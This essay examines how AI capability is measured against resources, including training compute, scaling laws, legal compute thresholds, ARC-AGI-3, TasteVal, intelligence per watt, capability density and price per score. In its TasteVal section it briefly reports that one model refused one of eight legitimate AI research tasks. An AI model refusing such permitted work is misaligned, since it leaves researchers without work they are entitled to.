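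Language models have had far larger increases in hardware than chess programs. In 2023 the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed measuring the intelligence of language models by computation, in *The (local) unit of intelligence is FLOPs*. He compared this to measuring wealth in dollars, which works reasonably well within one place and time. He thought one could similarly compare species within one genus by their number of neurons, and language models of one kind by the FLOPs used to train them.

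Barak argued that more training compute means more intelligence, but only for transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and only when developers follow the best known practice in matching computation to data. He called training compute an imperfect measure but probably a better one than IQ tests designed for humans. His claim is much more careful than the workshop proposal as Yudkowsky reported it, because Barak counts only computation that developers have already put to good use, which excludes idle hardware.

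One reader replied that "scaling compute on your hashmap won't produce intelligence". A hash map is a table of stored answers that a program can look up, and enlarging it only makes room for more answers. Barak's conditions exclude this example, but the reply shows how much those conditions matter. We know only from testing both that extra computation is worthwhile for transformers but not for hash maps.

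Barak himself noted that a small model can compete with one that has ten times as many parameters if its developers do a good job of adapting it after the main training. The larger model will have used roughly 100 times as much computation, because developers usually increase the data along with the parameters. He accounted for this by separating intelligence from usefulness. More than 99.9% of the computation went into the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and he thought nearly all the intelligence came from that phase. The later phase made the model useful, as a driver does a forklift.

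That division has since become hard to maintain. Developers now put far more computation into the later phase, especially into reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. The research group Epoch AI notes in *AI software progress*, a list of its work, that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on later training of a smaller model.

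GPT-5 was nevertheless clearly more capable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 came from the same company within a year of each other, so Barak's unit applies more narrowly than it seemed to. It ranks models correctly while the training method stays the same, but training methods in this field change often.

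### What ten times the computation buys

Researchers describe the effect of computation on language models with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's errors to the resources used to train it. The two best-known come from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. Kaplan's group found that errors fell smoothly as models grew, and advised developers to put most of any extra computation into larger models. Hoffmann's group, which trained a model called Chinchilla, found that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion.

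Training compute is approximately six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, took:

6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Scaling laws usually predict a model's *loss*, which is high when the model gives low probability to the words that actually come next. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because no reader could predict every word. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers and found that the avoidable part was proportional to C^(−0.093), where C is training compute. Ten times the computation therefore multiplies the avoidable loss by 10^(−0.093), or 0.81. Suppose it starts at 2:

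| Training compute | Avoidable loss | Improvement from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 2.00 | |
| 10 units | 1.61 | 0.39 |
| 100 units | 1.30 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 units | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 units | 0.85 | 0.20 |

The last tenfold increase adds 9,000 units of computation, compared with nine for the first, but reduces the avoidable loss by only about half as much. A developer would need about 1,700 times the computation to halve that loss. The exact amount depends on the data and on how the developer splits text into tokens. With the exponent of 0.154 that Hoffmann and colleagues found, 90 times the computation would be enough.

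Whether such returns are disappointing depends on the unit. On Ho and colleagues' scale, capability rises by about 0.39 for each tenfold increase in computation, so the returns diminish there too. But scores on that scale closely track how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete. The formula they fitted to the two measures implies that ten times the computation lets a model complete tasks that take people about four times as long. If an employer would pay four times as much for a task that takes four times as long, the returns look much better than they do when measured by loss.

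At this rate, a developer who relied on computation alone would need about 28 times as much to get from GPT-4.5's score to GPT-5's, but OpenAI did it with less.

### How well does computation predict test scores?

A scaling law describes models that one group trained in one way. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to see how well computation predicts results across the industry. They related each model's training compute to its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while accounting for who released the model and when.

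A tenfold increase in computation raised scores by 0.79 in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers after correcting for guesses. A model that starts at 50% would therefore score 69% after one tenfold increase, 83% after two and 91% after three.

Training compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores among all the models, and 45% among those from ten major developers. Training compute, release date and developer together left about 47% of the variation in the full set unexplained. Training compute is therefore a useful but rough predictor of a model's performance, even though it varied more than a thousandfold in this sample.

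Developers got very different results from the same amount of computation. Mertens and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek used its computation 2.3 times as efficiently as a typical small developer, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varied among models from the same developer, with a 41-fold difference between those near the top of the range and those near the bottom. On a mathematics test the difference was 186-fold, perhaps because some developers had trained their models specifically for mathematics.

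Some of this efficiency may come from computation that the count leaves out. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the small model's count omits the computation used to train the large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the large model's performance with about 3% of the computation, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Like the checkers program, it looks efficient because most of the computation happened earlier.

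Training compute mattered much more for the best models. Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 were the top scorers at the beginning and end of the period. From one to the other, training compute grew about 5,000-fold and the score rose from 30% to 85%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. At 0.79 for each tenfold increase in compute, this growth alone would have added 2.9. The researchers conclude that scale explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier.

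The conclusion assumes that a tenfold increase in training compute is worth the same for every model, and another of the researchers' regressions gives some reason to doubt this. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, a tenfold increase added only 0.47. At that rate, the 5,000-fold increase explains 1.7 of the 2.5, or about 70%. This is still most of the improvement, though the lower rate is based on only 61 models. GPT-4.5's training compute is also an outsider's guess, although the researchers found similar patterns when they left out models whose compute was guessed.

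The study excludes reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. These models use a lot of computation while answering, and the researchers had no figures for it. Most of the recent leaders are reasoning models, so training compute probably explains less of their advantage than of GPT-4.5's.

### Getting the same result from less computation

Mertens and colleagues also looked for the smallest model that could reach a modest score of 15%. Among the major developers, the computation needed to reach that score fell 50-fold in about two years. The general name for such improvement is algorithmic progress, although better training data also contributes to it.

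Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary enormously, partly because researchers measure different things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an earlier study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computation needed to predict text equally well halved every 8.4 months. Gundlach and colleagues added up the effects of particular inventions over the same years. Ho and colleagues used their scale that combines test results. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, used the models that needed the least computation to estimate how quickly the computation required to match an existing level of capability fell. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, retrained small models with the methods and data of successive years.

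| Estimate | Yearly fall in the computation needed |
|---|---|
| Study of 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold |
| Patel and Han, small models only | 1.6-fold |
| Epoch AI's overall guess | 10-fold (range 2 to 50) |

The calculation by Ho and colleagues shows how fragile these figures are. They assumed that a model's capability is:

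C = k × ln F + b

Here F is the model's training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. The estimates of k come from families of Llama models that Meta trained in the same way at several sizes. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The average values are 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which give a factor of exp(1.77), or about 6.

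When k is smaller, computation can explain less of the observed improvement, so more of it is attributed to methods in the formula. The fall per year is fourfold using only the Llama 2 family and twentyfold using only Llama 3.1. The researchers trust the Llama 3.1 figure least but had no strong reason to exclude it.

MIRI's estimate is high partly because catching up is easier than leading. The first model to reach a given level of performance may also have been unusually inefficient, so replacing it with an ordinary model looks like a breakthrough. Mertens and colleagues found the same contrast. Over a period in which the computation needed for a modest score fell 50-fold, the improvements that all developers shared accounted for only a factor of 7.5.

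### Better methods need the hardware too

Gundlach and colleagues question whether methods improve at a single rate. They took a modern small transformer and replaced its improvements one at a time with older versions, such as an older way of encoding word order. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the computation. All of them together, including the switch to transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7. Improvements often overlap, so a developer who has adopted one may gain less from the next.

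The largest gain in efficiency came from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with transformers, and it grew with the amount of computation used. A transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at reaching a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one, which takes more computation. Extending the trend to the computation that leading developers used in 2023 gives a factor of about 350. The researchers estimate that all the inventions they considered together improved efficiency by a factor of 3,360 at that scale, but perhaps by a factor of only 20 with 10¹⁶ FLOP.

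Assuming Moore's law, hardware became about 32 times as efficient over ten years. A developer with very little computation would have gained more from hardware than from methods, while one with a lot of computation would have gained about 100 times as much from methods. Developers needed a large computer to get most of the benefit from better methods.

These figures are uncertain because the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to budgets at least 10,000 times as large. Small changes in the estimated exponents change the final number a lot. But the pattern is plausible, and Hippke saw something similar in chess, where modern methods had less of an advantage on the slowest machines.

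Patel and Han's experiment suggests that data is the other main source of progress. They combined each year's published training methods, from 2019 to 2025, with each year's public collections of text, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The newer collections were much larger, but developers had also learned to filter them, for example by training a program to predict which pages would improve a model.

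Models trained on the Pile, a large collection that mixes web text with scientific papers, patents and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on a small collection of pages that Reddit users had recommended. This result counts against measuring a system by how much data it takes in. However, Patel and Han think that larger models would do better with the Pile than with the smaller collection, and that filtering generally matters less for larger models.

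They also warn against dismissing the work on methods, which they think mattered mainly because it let developers use more computation. Without it, training runs on very large clusters of chips would have become unstable, run out of memory or taken too long. The 5,000-fold increase in computation behind GPT-4.5 was therefore partly due to advances in software.

### Effective compute

Since a FLOP now achieves more than it used to, some researchers multiply training compute by the gain in efficiency since a reference date and call the result effective compute. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods that need only a fifth of the computation that last year's methods did. The model's effective compute is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by last year's standard, because the laboratory would have needed that much a year ago to train the same model.

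*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a conservative estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. The estimate multiplies growth in the computation used for the largest training runs, which has been about fourfold a year over the past decade, by the gains from better methods.

Correcting FLOP counts for better methods improves on using raw counts, and could explain how GPT-5 overtook GPT-4.5 with less raw computation. But the correction works neatly only if a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out. If transformers are 8 times as efficient as LSTMs at a small scale and 350 times as efficient at a large one, no single multiplier is right for both.

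The choice of reference model matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever larger models of one modern type, a transformer that uses only part of its network for each token. The models' efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63% a year, because their advantage over LSTMs increases with scale, while their efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. The developer has invented nothing new, so the growth relative to LSTMs comes entirely from buying more computation.

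An engineer can count raw FLOPs without testing the model, which was the attraction of the workshop proposal. Finding the multiplier for effective compute, however, requires training or testing models and comparing their results. A laboratory can therefore use effective compute to summarise progress it has already measured, but not as a substitute for measuring it.

### Computation thresholds in law

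Governments have used training compute to decide which AI models deserve closer attention. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Such models count as posing systemic risk, and their providers have extra duties.

The EU began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

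California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the computation for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The heaviest obligations apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review.

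Both laws use a compute threshold much like a medical screening test, and neither equates computation with intelligence. A screening test is cheap and somewhat inaccurate, and it is used to decide who needs a better test. Training compute is useful for screening because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model, and because it is harder to dispute than a test score.

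Supporters of SB 53 quoted in a California Legislature bill analysis defended the threshold by saying that it affects only companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The findings of Mertens and colleagues also help their case, since the most capable models in their data were mostly those with the most computation.

The main criticism is that algorithmic progress makes the threshold less effective over time. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026. If it falls tenfold a year, the model would take 10²². Either would fall below both laws' thresholds despite being as capable as a model the EU law would have covered three years earlier.

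*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that the method could eventually fail, for example if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. An RTX 5090, a current consumer card, does about 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations in a month at full speed. The EU's threshold is 37,000 times higher. By this rough estimate, threefold progress a year would close the gap in nearly ten years, and tenfold progress in less than five. It would take longer if Gundlach and colleagues are right that methods improve more slowly at small scales.

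In Europe, critics have mostly pushed in the opposite direction. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months, and the Commission had not committed to an update (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

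Both complaints can be right, because they concern two different purposes, and one threshold can't serve both for long. A government that wants to catch every model above a fixed level of danger has to lower the threshold as methods improve, while one that wants to watch only the few most advanced models has to raise it as computers become more powerful.

The two laws also differ in how easily officials can change the threshold. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law. In California, according to a State Assembly analysis, legislators removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes to the Legislature.

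Moving the threshold would not help with a small model that got its ability from a larger teacher model, or with one that gains much of its ability from long reasoning after training. Under the EU's rules, the Commission can also designate such models if their capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts have supported a procedure for rebutting the presumption when a large model turns out to be weak.

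## How is capability per unit of resource measured today?

A regulator can use training compute to decide which models to examine, but not to judge how well a developer used that compute. Several newer measures relate a system's test results to a resource it uses. Depending on the measure, that resource is the number of moves it makes in an unfamiliar game, the computer time its experiments take, its electricity use, its size or the price of its answers. These are the closest working equivalents of Yudkowsky's idea of measuring results relative to resources, though they use test scores instead of bits.

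Nearly all current measures of capability per unit of resource leave out the resources used to train the system. They can also rank the same systems differently, because a system that uses little of one resource may use a lot of another.

### Learning from little experience

The AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He did not count memory or processing power. The resources in his definition are *priors*, which are whatever the system knows before it starts, and *experience*, the practice or data it receives. Without its weights and averages, his formula is roughly:

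Intelligence = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is high when the system can't solve the task by repeating what worked in training. All three quantities depend on Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's measure does, so nobody can calculate them exactly.

Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new board game, one after 50 practice games and the other after five million. Under Chollet's definition, the first program scores far higher. If instead it learned quickly only because its programmer had supplied a table of good moves, the table would count as prior knowledge and lower its score. The definition therefore addresses the objection that a program's efficiency may come from its programmer.

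Chollet agrees with Yudkowsky that intelligence is a kind of efficiency, but Chollet's formula would not lower a program's score for spending a century thinking about 50 games. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is one sign of intelligence but doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to it.

Chollet published a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules involve only things that nearly everyone understands, such as objects and symmetry, so that people and machines start with similar priors. Every puzzle is different, so memorised answers should not help.

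The test did not measure efficiency directly, because a correct answer earned the same mark however the solver found it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute force, searching through combinations of hand-written operations.

Experience is also hard to control. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC puzzles, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or any colours. The model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which are the colours ARC uses for those numbers. The foundation infers that the model's training included a lot of ARC data, and suspects that leading models have been trained, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of similar puzzles. Such training would lower a model's intelligence under Chollet's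 formula, but the test score is not adjusted for it.

### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, scores efficiency. It consists of simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out what each control does and what counts as winning. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the benchmark includes only games that at least two of them completed.

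The scoring compares the number of actions a model takes on a level, a, with the number a fairly good human player took, h. If five people finished the level, for example, h comes from the third best. The score is:

Level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the human takes 10 actions and the model takes 20, the model scores 25%. If the model takes 100, it scores 1%. The cap of 1.15 limits the credit for beating the human. A level the model doesn't finish scores zero. Later levels count for more because a player can sometimes get through the early ones by luck.

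The foundation squares the ratio to penalise inefficiency more heavily, but squaring can change which model scores higher. Suppose two levels count equally and the human takes 12 actions on each. One model takes 20 actions on each level, and another takes 12 on the first level and never finishes the second. The first model scores 36% and the second model 50% with squaring, but they would score 60% and 50% without it.

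Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for an hour before each move without lowering its score, and its training is not counted either. The foundation says it chose to let actions stand in for data, time, computation and risk. This choice makes it possible to compare a model with a person, and it penalises systems that try everything. But a model may need few actions because it learns quickly, thinks for a long time or has practised on similar games, and its score is the same in each case.

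The foundation's leaderboard plots each result against the cost of the run, which shows some of what the score omits. Testing a leading model on the whole set costs tens of thousands of dollars. Like Yudkowsky's partial ordering, the plot makes it unnecessary to decide how many dollars an action is worth.

At the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, 0.50%. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. If it finished every level with the same efficiency, it took about 12% more actions than the human players (1/√0.79 ≈ 1.125). It could also have failed some levels and been more efficient on the others.

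Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, in a run that ARC Prize verified. Fable did slightly better on the standard setup, but we can't tell from these figures how it would do with a setup adapted to it.

The foundation had already seen that a model's score can depend heavily on its *harness*, the software that surrounds the model and may, for instance, keep notes for it or give it tools. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The foundation keeps specially built harnesses off its official leaderboard because it says the scores partly reflect the intelligence of the people who built them. As an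 example, it has a harness of its own that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that humans made.

This policy makes sense for comparing models, but someone buying a working system will care more about how well the model and harness perform together. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that we shouldn't define good reasoning as humanlike efficiency. A player who can try moves without penalty may be right to explore more and think less. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests in this tradition may measure skill at one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

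### Computer time for research

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments, a task closer to ordinary work. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, including choosing training data for a language model and making a model resist malicious prompts. They keep the details secret so that developers can't train models on them.

The model under test acts as a researcher. It proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent writes the program, runs it and reports back, and the model interprets the result and proposes another experiment. The coding agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, so that the test measures the choice of experiments and not programming skill. The model can use one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, for up to 40 hours within a total of 120 hours.

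For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and budget, but without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

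Compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed / chip hours the model needed, for the same score

If an expert reaches a given score in 40 hours and a model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. They count the weaker attempt's full time budget, but only the time the stronger attempt took to reach that score.

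This is very close to Yudkowsky's question at the workshop, with "the same task" defined exactly. Because it compares resources only where the results are equal, it also avoids the main fault of dividing results by resources, which is that the ratio favours whoever stops soonest.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.3, so it typically needed less than half the chip time of the best expert. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there are only eight tasks, one of which Opus 5.5 refused to do, and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude from task to task. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, whereas it previously took 14 months to double.

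Progress looks much slower when measured by the quality of the final result. The best models' results relative to the experts', regardless of chip time, have doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant acceleration. Models now reach the experts' level much faster, but they have not exceeded it by nearly as large a factor.

The chip hours include the experiments but not the model's own reasoning, so a model can use fewer chip hours by reasoning more. Claude Opus 5.0 had a higher multiplier when it reasoned more. When Jaffe and Sherburn also made it keep reasoning between experiments, its multiplier rose by a further 38% and its total cost by 53%, though the rise in the multiplier could be due to chance. The count also leaves out the models' training and the years the experts spent learning their profession.

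In these tasks, unlike in most research, the researcher can quickly get a reliable score for each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. They also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found no newly invented components in those or in the experts' submissions.

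### Accuracy per watt

Electricity is a convenient resource to count because engineers can measure it on any chip. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, wanted to know how much of the work done in data centres could move to people's own computers. They tested more than 20 language models that are small enough to run locally, using about a million questions and requests. Their measure is:

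Intelligence per watt = average accuracy / average power in watts

In 2023, the best local model tested in "Intelligence per Watt" succeeded on 23.2% of the queries, running on a good workstation chip of the time. In 2025, the best local model succeeded on 71.3%, running on an Apple M4 Max. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold, which the paper attributes to a 3.1-fold gain from better models and a 1.7-fold gain from better hardware.

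However, a watt is a rate of energy use, so the measure ignores how long an answer takes. A chip that draws 100 watts for an hour scores the same as an equally accurate one that draws 100 watts for a second. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore also divide accuracy by the energy used per query, in joules. (One joule is one watt for one second.) Accuracy per joule improved 18-fold, with 3.1-fold from better models and 5.9-fold from better hardware, because newer chips both draw less power and finish sooner. Models contributed more than hardware to the improvement in accuracy per watt, however.

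Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that systems rank the same by accuracy per watt as by accuracy per joule. An Nvidia B200, a data-centre chip, gets 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of the M4 Max and 1.6 to 2.3 times the accuracy per joule. These comparisons used one query at a time. A data-centre chip gets 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule when it handles 64 queries together as when it handles them one by one, so its advantage in normal use is probably much larger.

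Like other simple ratios, accuracy per watt can give high scores to systems that do very little. One of the tests has ten possible answers to each question, so a chip that drew one watt and guessed at random would get 10% right. Its accuracy per watt would be 0.1, about 24 times that of the best system in 2025. Saad-Falcon and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting accuracy, but anyone who compared systems by the ratio alone would rank the guessing chip above the best system.

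The measure counts only the power the AI chip draws while generating answers. It excludes the power drawn by the rest of the computer and the energy used to manufacture the chip and train the model.

### Capability per parameter

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, instead counted parameters. They define a model's capability density as:

Capability density = effective parameters / actual parameters

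A model's effective number of parameters is the number that a standard reference model would need to perform as well. If a model with 3 billion parameters matches a reference model with 6 billion, its density is 6 billion divided by 3 billion, or 2.

They trained only small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a curve relating size to the models' errors on test answers. A second curve, fitted to a set of stronger models, relates errors to test scores. To find a model's effective size, they use the second curve to convert its score to an error level, then the first to convert that error level to a size.

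Among 29 models with openly available weights, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. A later version of the study covered 51 models and found a doubling every 3.5 months from February 2023 to April 2025, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* from Tsinghua University. At that rate, developers can reach the same score a year later with about an eleventh as many parameters. The researchers call this trend the densing law.

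The strongest model isn't always the densest. Llama-3.1-405B was among the best open models when Xiao and colleagues wrote, but several much smaller models had higher densities. They conclude that developers should aim for density instead of size. That is sensible when a model has to fit on a phone, but a researcher who needs to solve the hardest problems may still prefer the large model.

Density also omits training, and here the omission matters a great deal, because Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the growth in density to more and better training data. Meta trained its first Llama models on up to 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. By Meta's own figures, the 65-billion-parameter version of the first Llama scored 63.4% on the knowledge test MMLU, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 66.6%. The newer model did slightly better with an eighth of the parameters.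 Six times parameters times tokens gives the training compute:

- Llama 65B: 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP.
- Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

So the smaller model took about 30% more computation to train. It is still much better for users, because a smaller model costs less to run each time they ask a question. But Meta achieved the higher density largely by training for longer, so the eightfold saving in parameters doesn't mean the model learned eight times as efficiently.

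A model's parameter count can mean the number of parameters it stores or the number it uses for each token, and in some models the second is much smaller. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B stores nearly 120 billion parameters and uses about 5 billion for each token, while Qwen3-14B uses all 14 billion. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-120B answered 71.4% of queries correctly and Qwen3-14B answered 60.0%. GPT-OSS-120B needs about a third of the computation per token but roughly eight times as much storage for its parameters.

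The rate of growth also depends on the tests. Most of the tests Xiao and colleagues used involve reasoning, mathematics or programming, where training can compensate for a model's small size. Recall of obscure facts seems to depend much more on how many parameters a model has to store them in. Density also excludes the computation a model uses while answering. Xiao and colleagues suggest that researchers replace parameters with FLOPs per answer as models reason for longer.

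### The price of a test score

Price has one large advantage over these measures, which is that it combines chips, electricity and memory in a single unit. In a study for Epoch AI, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated how quickly the price of a given level of performance is falling. They worked out the cheapest way to reach a particular score on each of five tests of mathematics, science and games, at different dates over about three years.

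They found that the price falls by about 47% each quarter, which is nearly a 13-fold fall over a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold for games. The price of a given score fell fastest just after a model first reached it, at about 75-fold a year, compared with 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profits rather than better technology.

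*The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributed it to a mixture of economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. Xiao and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of the mixture. From December 2022 to August 2024, the price of a million tokens from a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.075, or 267-fold. If density doubled every 3.3 months, it rose about 67-fold over those 20 months. Even if the cost of running a model falls in proportion to its size, smaller models explain only a 67-fold fall in price, which leaves a further fourfold fall to explain. Better software for running the models, cheaper chips and lower profit margins could all have contributed to that remainder.

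Companies can also sell below cost. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy to users. Another reader noted that finished work costs more than a correct answer on a test, because it also includes failed attempts and a person's time to check the results. Customers pay towards training only if the seller sets its prices high enough to recover the cost.

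Market conditions can change prices even when the technology stays the same. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that AI token prices and AI chip rental prices moved in opposite directions during 2026. Estimating how much hardware an answer requires from its price could therefore be badly misleading.

### How the choice of resource can reverse a ranking

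The measures differ in how fast they suggest AI is improving, as well as in what they count.

| Measure | Resource counted | Main omissions | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 score | Actions in the game | Thinking, training | From under 1% to 79% in eight months |
| TasteVal compute multiplier | Chip hours for experiments | The model's thinking, training | 16-fold a year since December 2025 |
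| Intelligence per watt | Average power while answering | Time taken, training | 2.3-fold a year |
| Capability density | Parameters | Training data, computation per answer | 11-fold a year |
| Price of a given score | Dollars | Subsidies, checking the answers | 13-fold a year |

Multiplying these rates together would be a mistake because they overlap. A model with fewer parameters uses less electricity and is cheaper to run, so the fall in price already reflects rising density.

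TasteVal measures the same work in both chip hours and dollars, and the two measures rank Claude Opus 4.8 and the human experts in opposite orders. Opus 4.8 had a compute multiplier of 0.84, meaning it needed 1/0.84, or 1.19, times as many chip hours as the best expert to reach the same score. The expert therefore ranks first in chip hours, although the margin is small enough to be due to chance.

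The model's runs cost far less than the experts'. An average run with Opus 4.8 cost $190 in fees for the AI models involved. Forty hours on the chip, at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, add at most $100, for a total of at most $290. The average expert's run cost about 31 times as much, at $9,123, including a salary of $119 an hour.

With more expensive experiments, the expert could also cost less overall than Opus 4.8. The best expert needs about 6.4 fewer chip hours than the 40 that Opus 4.8 needs, but costs about $8,800 more apart from chip time. The expert is cheaper overall if an hour of experiments costs more than about $1,400, the price of running about 550 H100s at once. Leading AI companies use far larger clusters. This cost comparison assumes that the multiplier of 0.84 would be the same for such large experiments, which nobody has tested.

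Claude Opus 5.5 beats the experts on both counts, since it needed fewer chip hours and cost only $282 a run. Including training could change this ranking. For example, if a model cost $1 billion to train and was used for a million research projects, training would add $1,000 to each, and the model would still be much cheaper than the expert. With only 100,000 projects, training would add $10,000 to each, making the expert cheaper.
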